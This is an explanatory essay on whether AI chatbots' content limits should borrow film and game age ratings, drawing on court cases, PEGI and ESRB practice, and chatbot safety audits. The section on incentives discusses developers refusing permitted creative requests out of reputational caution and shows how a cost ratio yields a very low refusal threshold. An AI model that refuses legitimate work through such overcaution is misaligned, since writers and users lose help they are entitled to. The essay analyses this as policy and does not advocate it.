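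The ESRB will not copy PEGI's new rules on loot boxes because it thinks the change could confuse parents, according to Wccftech's *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes*. That concern is reasonable, since a PEGI 16 can now mean realistic killing or a football game with card packs, and a parent who worries about only one of them has to read the description beside the number. But parents who look only at the age would miss a separate American notice. Designers of a chatbot label would face the same choice, and a separate description of romance, memory and role-play would probably tell parents more than a single age.

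### How far boards could extend this to chatbots

A ratings board could ask a developer whether its chatbot plays romantic partners, remembers personal disclosures, sends messages to bring users back or edits photographs of people. Like loot boxes, these are product features. PEGI's rule on games that penalize players for staying away already resembles a rule that a companion chatbot should not reproach a child for being away for a day.

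A chatbot's conduct is harder to rate than a fixed feature, such as a game's button for reporting other players, because conduct varies between conversations. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 74% of the cases that needed one. A ratings board would have to decide what rate was good enough and then measure it. The institute uses a threshold of 95% for the most severe harms. ChatGPT failed to give a resource for about 52 of the 201 crisis prompts, and that threshold would allow ten failures if it were applied to all of them.

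The result could also go out of date quickly. On prompts about depression, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% between the two rounds of testing. A label based on the July result would have been misleading by September, even though the product was still called ChatGPT. To keep the label accurate, a board would need to retest after every major update and have clinicians judge the replies, which is closer to continuing safety inspection than to film rating.

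PEGI's labels also have limited reach, since they don't appear in Apple's iOS store or on Steam, a large computer game store. In its survey, half of the parents who knew the labels said they always followed them, and another 25% said they used them but did not always follow them.

An age label also can't protect someone who isn't using the product. If Grok were rated 18 and verified every user's age correctly, an adult could still use it to digitally undress a colleague in a photograph. Adults can become dependent on chatbots too. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who was not involved in the ChatGPT assessment, told NPR that humanlike language was not acceptable for children and "probably not for adults as well".

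Australian legislators have started to address these harms separately from age ratings. In 2026 the lower house voted to expand a bill's definition of harmful material and conduct to include chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The change would require services to protect children from such behaviour without banning children from chatbots.

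The resulting Act also lets eSafety order the removal or blocking of services that predominantly make fake nude images, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported when the powers took effect. Those orders protect the person in the picture whatever the user's age. Grok might fall outside this power, though, because people also use it for other things.

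## The arguments for and against borrowing a rating standard

The dispute over borrowing a rating standard is about what a model may depict, since film ratings were not designed to cover emotional dependence or fake nudes. Supporters argue that ratings already settle what may be depicted, in a form the public understands. Opponents doubt that a standard for films still makes sense in software that refuses requests.

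### Familiar labels

Parents have used film ratings for decades, and they probably learn more from a "15" rating than from the phrase "extreme gore". A writer also benefits from a limit she can look up before starting a chapter. Both benefits depend on people knowing what a rating allows and on a model applying it roughly as the ratings board would.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Recognising a symbol is easier than knowing what it permits, and the meaning of PG-13 has changed over time. Familiarity with a rating doesn't show that its age threshold is right. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, PG-13 exists because the director Steven Spielberg found PG too broad for the violence in his own films, and he suggested PG-14.

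Supporters can reply that a developer's private definition of "extreme" is even harder to predict. A user who thinks a model has misapplied the BBFC's standard for a 15 can at least cite the published criteria and films the board passed.

### Consultation and appeals

Another argument for borrowing is that a standard shaped by thousands of people has more authority than one written by a company's staff. This argument is stronger for the BBFC than for the American board, whose raters stand in for the public. Even the BBFC's authority is limited, because the people it consulted judged films, not chatbots.

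Film companies can also appeal against a rating, but AI users have had much less recourse. In late 2023, ChatGPT's notice on flagged text invited users to report mistakes because their input would "aid our research", as Mahomed and colleagues recorded, but it did not promise that anyone would reconsider the decision.

A developer that borrowed a rating board's criteria would not also get the board's appeals process. Film appeals can also take longer than a novelist will wait for a decision on one scene. The developer could instead have an independent panel review a sample of disputed refusals each month and publish its rulings, which would gradually build a set of worked examples like the one a rating board has.

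### A check on incentives

A developer may refuse too much because a news story about a gory output hurts it more than a novelist's annoyance. If it considers one unacceptable scene as bad as 200 wrongful refusals, it will do better to refuse whenever the chance that a scene is unacceptable exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. A company that makes money from erotic chat has the opposite incentive. Supporters of borrowing a rating standard argue that neither company should decide alone what "unacceptable" means.

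But borrowing a rating standard changes only the definition of acceptable content, not how cautiously a developer applies it. A developer that adopted the BBFC's 15 rating for teenagers, but weighed mistaken refusals against mistaken approvals as before, would still refuse any scene with more than a 0.5% chance of being rated 18. The standard restrains the developer only if outsiders can measure how often the model is too strict or too lenient.

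Ratings do make that measurement easier. In the television audit, 96% of the shows had at least one GPT-3.5 script flagged, which sounds worse than it is because the average show had about 66 scripts. But the TV-PG and TV-14 labels made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that the flagged shows were too strong for its users.

### Whose standard it is

Borrowing a rating label does not give a company the process that made parents trust that label, as the Motion Picture Association objected when Meta invoked PG-13. The best reply is that a developer could build some of that process itself by paying trained raters to grade a random sample of its model's scenes and publishing how often they found one too strong for the rating. Parents would still be relying on a sample, whereas the American board watches every film it rates.

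A private American board has no obvious standing to decide what a Kenyan or Swedish teenager may read. This objection assumes that people should have a say in the standards they live under. If so, it also applies to the AI developer's own rules, which Kenyan parents didn't choose either.

A developer could follow each country's ratings instead, but it would then adopt local prejudices along with local standards. A model that copied the bias alleged in Australia's ratings of sex scenes might write a love scene for a man and a woman but refuse the same scene for two men. To avoid that, the developer would have to overrule the ratings board and defend its own judgement.

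### When advice becomes a prohibition

On 1 July 1970, a couple in Kenosha, Wisconsin, took their children and three of the children's friends to see *Woodstock*. The film was rated R, so under-17s needed a parent or guardian with them. The friends' parents had agreed to the trip, but the city had made the film industry's ratings legally binding, and the cinema turned the group away because the children had no birth certificates to show who their parents were.

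The parents sued, and in *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970) a federal judge temporarily stopped the city from enforcing its rule. The city argued that it was classifying films, not censoring them, but the judge replied that even a partial restriction on speech can be unlawful.

Kenosha would have let the children in if they had come back with the right papers. An AI model that refuses an adult's request because the scene would be rated 18 is stricter, since nothing the adult could present would change the result. The objection is that a rating is legitimate only if it leaves the choice to viewers or their parents, and a refusal takes that choice away.

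Supporters can largely meet this objection by applying the rating only to teenagers' accounts and letting parents adjust it. For adults, the model could write the scene and mention that a film version would probably be rated 18. Supporters can also point out that a company's refusal, unlike a state ban, leaves the novelist free to write the scene herself or try another model. That reply would be much weaker if every large developer adopted the same limit.

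### Novels have no age ratings

Most countries have no age-rating system for prose fiction, so a model that applies the film standard to prose may refuse to write a story for a 15-year-old that a bookshop would sell her. In a 2006 court brief, the American Booksellers Foundation for Free Expression's *Hatch v. Entertainment Software Association*, American publishers and booksellers said that some of their members' works, including photographs in books, would apparently be rated M under the video game ratings.

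Texas tried to introduce ratings for school library books in 2023. According to the court summary of *Book People, Inc. v. Wong* (2024), its law required vendors to issue sexual-content ratings for all the library materials they had ever sold to public schools or would sell in future. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld an order stopping the state's education commissioner from enforcing the requirement. The court rejected the state's argument that the ratings would be the government's own speech, partly because there was no history of book ratings, as LexBlog's *In Bed with Book Vendors* (2024) explains.

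Texas also argued that it was only requiring vendors to disclose facts. AEI's *Forcing Businesses to Rate Their Own Speech* quotes the court's answer that the ratings were "neither factual nor uncontroversial", because vendors would have to weigh many factors in context. A model rating its own draft would have to make a similar judgement. Reason's *Texas Can't Force Book Vendors To Rate Books According to Sexual Content* (2025) reports that a district judge ruled in October 2025 that the rating requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

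Books have norms even without formal ratings. Publishers market some novels to children and others to teenagers, and school librarians choose what to stock. A chatbot, unlike a bookshop, can also make a scene more graphic each time a reader asks. These are reasons to have some limit on prose for teenagers, but they don't show that the limit should be the same as for film. The case for a film standard is much stronger for generated video, which audiences see and hear as they do a film.

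### Why American courts rejected private ratings as law

Kenosha was one of several American governments that tried to give private ratings legal force. Courts objected mainly that these laws were too vague or that they improperly delegated power. A law is too vague if people can't tell what it forbids. Officials can then enforce it as they please, and speakers avoid lawful material to be safe. A law improperly delegates power if the legislature lets someone else, such as a private association, decide what is illegal.

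A Pennsylvania law made it a crime to use a film's industry rating to advertise it as suitable for families, and then show anything unsuitable by the industry's standards during the same performance. A second offence could bring two years in prison. In *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970), three federal judges struck the law down as vague. The statute didn't define "suitable for family or children's viewing", and the ratings did not correspond to that phrase. The judges also found that the association had "no defined standards or criteria". Its twelve raters graded films by their individual reactions.

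The law also gave cinemas a perverse incentive to show unrated films, because it applied only to cinemas that showed rated ones.

The Kenosha judge focused more on who made the decision. The city had a written definition of material harmful to minors, but applied it only if a citizen appealed against a rating. A private association made the first decision, using standards that neither the city nor the court knew. The judge thought this reversed the burden of proof, because the censor should have to prove that a film is unprotected.

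Publishing better criteria, as the American film board now does, would answer some of these complaints, but a later case suggests that this may not be enough. In 2006, Minnesota passed a law that would have fined under-17s up to $25 for buying or renting games that the ESRB had rated M or AO. The state argued that Kenosha's only mistake was relying on unclear standards. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), a federal court rejected that reading and objected to the delegation itself, because the ESRB was "a private body with no duty to answer to the public" and only publishers could challenge its ratings. The state also hadn't shown that different panels of raters would reach the same result. An appeals court upheld the order blocking the law in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Swanson* (2008).

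The film association joined the booksellers' brief against Minnesota. The groups argued that definitions that work well as advice are too vague to carry state penalties. They asked, for example, what "extreme blood" was and whether a realistic Olympic boxing game could be rated AO. They also warned that legal force would give rating boards a reason to relax their standards or abandon ratings. The groups had an interest in avoiding regulation, but the warning is plausible, because an industry that funds its own ratings can stop issuing them.

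These cases limit what governments may do. They don't prevent a private developer from following PG-13, but their reasoning is still a useful test of the developer's policy. Users should be able to find out what the standard is, and someone else should be able to challenge how the developer applies it.

### Public boards and the Texas app law

Making the board public solves only part of the problem. Dallas had its own classification board, which had to go to court if a cinema rejected its decision that a film was "not suitable" for young people, and the court would consider the matter afresh. The ordinance, quoted by Justia, covered films likely to give the young the impression that certain conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted". The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance by eight votes to one because it gave too little guidance to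 the film industry or the board, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld a more general law on material harmful to minors.

In Australia, Parliament sets the Classification Board's criteria and distributors can challenge its decisions in court, so the objection that a private body is making law does not apply. Public oversight does not make the criteria precise, however, so an Australian developer who uses R 18+ may find it no easier to apply than PG-13, even though it is a more accountable standard.

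A recent Texas law requires developers to rate each app for one of four age groups and requires app stores to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, according to Goldman's *Texas Judge Enjoins App Store Authentication Law*. AEI's *Protecting Minors on Mobile Devices* reports that a district judge blocked the law, finding it "impermissibly vague" to hold developers liable for wrong ratings without telling them how to choose the right one.

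In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce its app store law during the appeal. The court thought the law was probably not vague, because a developer that applies "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith is not liable for a wrong rating. The Supreme Court then declined to intervene while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*).

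This was a preliminary ruling, and one of the three judges agreed only with its outcome. But the Texas law differs from the older ones. In Kenosha, a private rating determined which films children could not see alone, whereas in Texas an industry standard protects a developer from liability and a parent decides whether the child gets the app. A chatbot developer could therefore have a legal reason to use a recognised standard for its app's label, though the ruling does not address using one for each scene the chatbot writes.

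### Other foundations for a content policy

Besides age ratings and its own intuition, a developer could base its content policy on evidence of harm, expertise in child development, the law, users' choices or a consultation of its own.

| Basis | What it helps settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Age ratings | Which age group a filmed scene suits | Prose, the chatbot's conduct, adults' requests |
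| Evidence of harm | Which dangers justify a limit | Most limits based on taste |
| Child-development expertise | How to treat teenagers of different ages | What adults may have |
| Law | What a developer must do or avoid | Most choices about legal content |
| User choice | What an adult or family wants | Harm to other people |
| Direct consultation | What people accept from this product | Risks that participants cannot see |

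**Evidence of harm** seems the most principled basis, but developers would set few limits on fictional violence if they demanded the proof that American courts do. In the Minnesota case, the state relied on a 2004 analysis that combined earlier studies of violent games. The judge found it impossible to tell whether the games made people violent or violent people chose the games. Another appeals court found no "substantial evidence" that such games harmed minors psychologically, according to a list of rulings from the Entertainment Software Association (2024), the games industry's trade body. These rulings are old, and a developer can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government needs to restrict speech. But even good evidence that violent scenes harm some children probably wouldn't show whether a particular stabbing should be rated 12A or 15.

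Child-development experts can help with questions that film boards rarely consider. OpenAI showed an early draft of its principles for teenagers to the American Psychological Association, which encourages developers to be more protective of younger users. This advice supports using several age levels, as rating systems do, and OpenAI's single standard for ages 13 to 17 doesn't fully reflect it. Experts still can't decide for parents how much swearing is acceptable.

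The law sets some firm limits, but American law on chatbots is unsettled, and a developer that waited for the courts would have no policy in the meantime. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, restrict content and would fail the courts' strictest test. AFPI, another advocacy group, replies that chatbots are interactive and personalised, so legislators can require age checks and parental controls without violating the First Amendment. The two positions are partly compatible, because a parental control doesn't have to dictate what a chatbot may write. The full Fifth Circuit has agreed to rehear a case about a separate Texas law that requires companies to filter content for minors, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

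*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for **user choice**. Alex Ambrose, who works on children's online safety as a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a non-profit think tank, says legislators are applying failed social media rules, including content restrictions, to chatbots. She argues that if the government defines harmful content, it probably violates the First Amendment, and that if companies have to define it, they may block useful material about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid being sued. She prefers parental controls, shared industry standards, and an optional setting on a child's device that signals to apps that the user is underage.

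Ambrose writes about legislation, not film ratings, and offers no new data on how content limits affect children. Her objection to vague definitions of harm could favour a published rating, which is more specific. Her argument for parental choice is harder for supporters of anchoring to answer, because families differ and a fixed PG-13 limit treats them all alike. A rating that parents can raise or lower would meet most of that concern. It would not help children whose parents never open the settings, and a user cannot consent on behalf of a stranger in a photograph.

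A developer could consult people directly about its own product instead of relying on answers people gave about films. This would take a lot of work, because the developer would need enough participants in each country and would have to repeat the consultation as attitudes changed. Existing ratings could reduce that work by supplying a first guess at each boundary for participants to correct.
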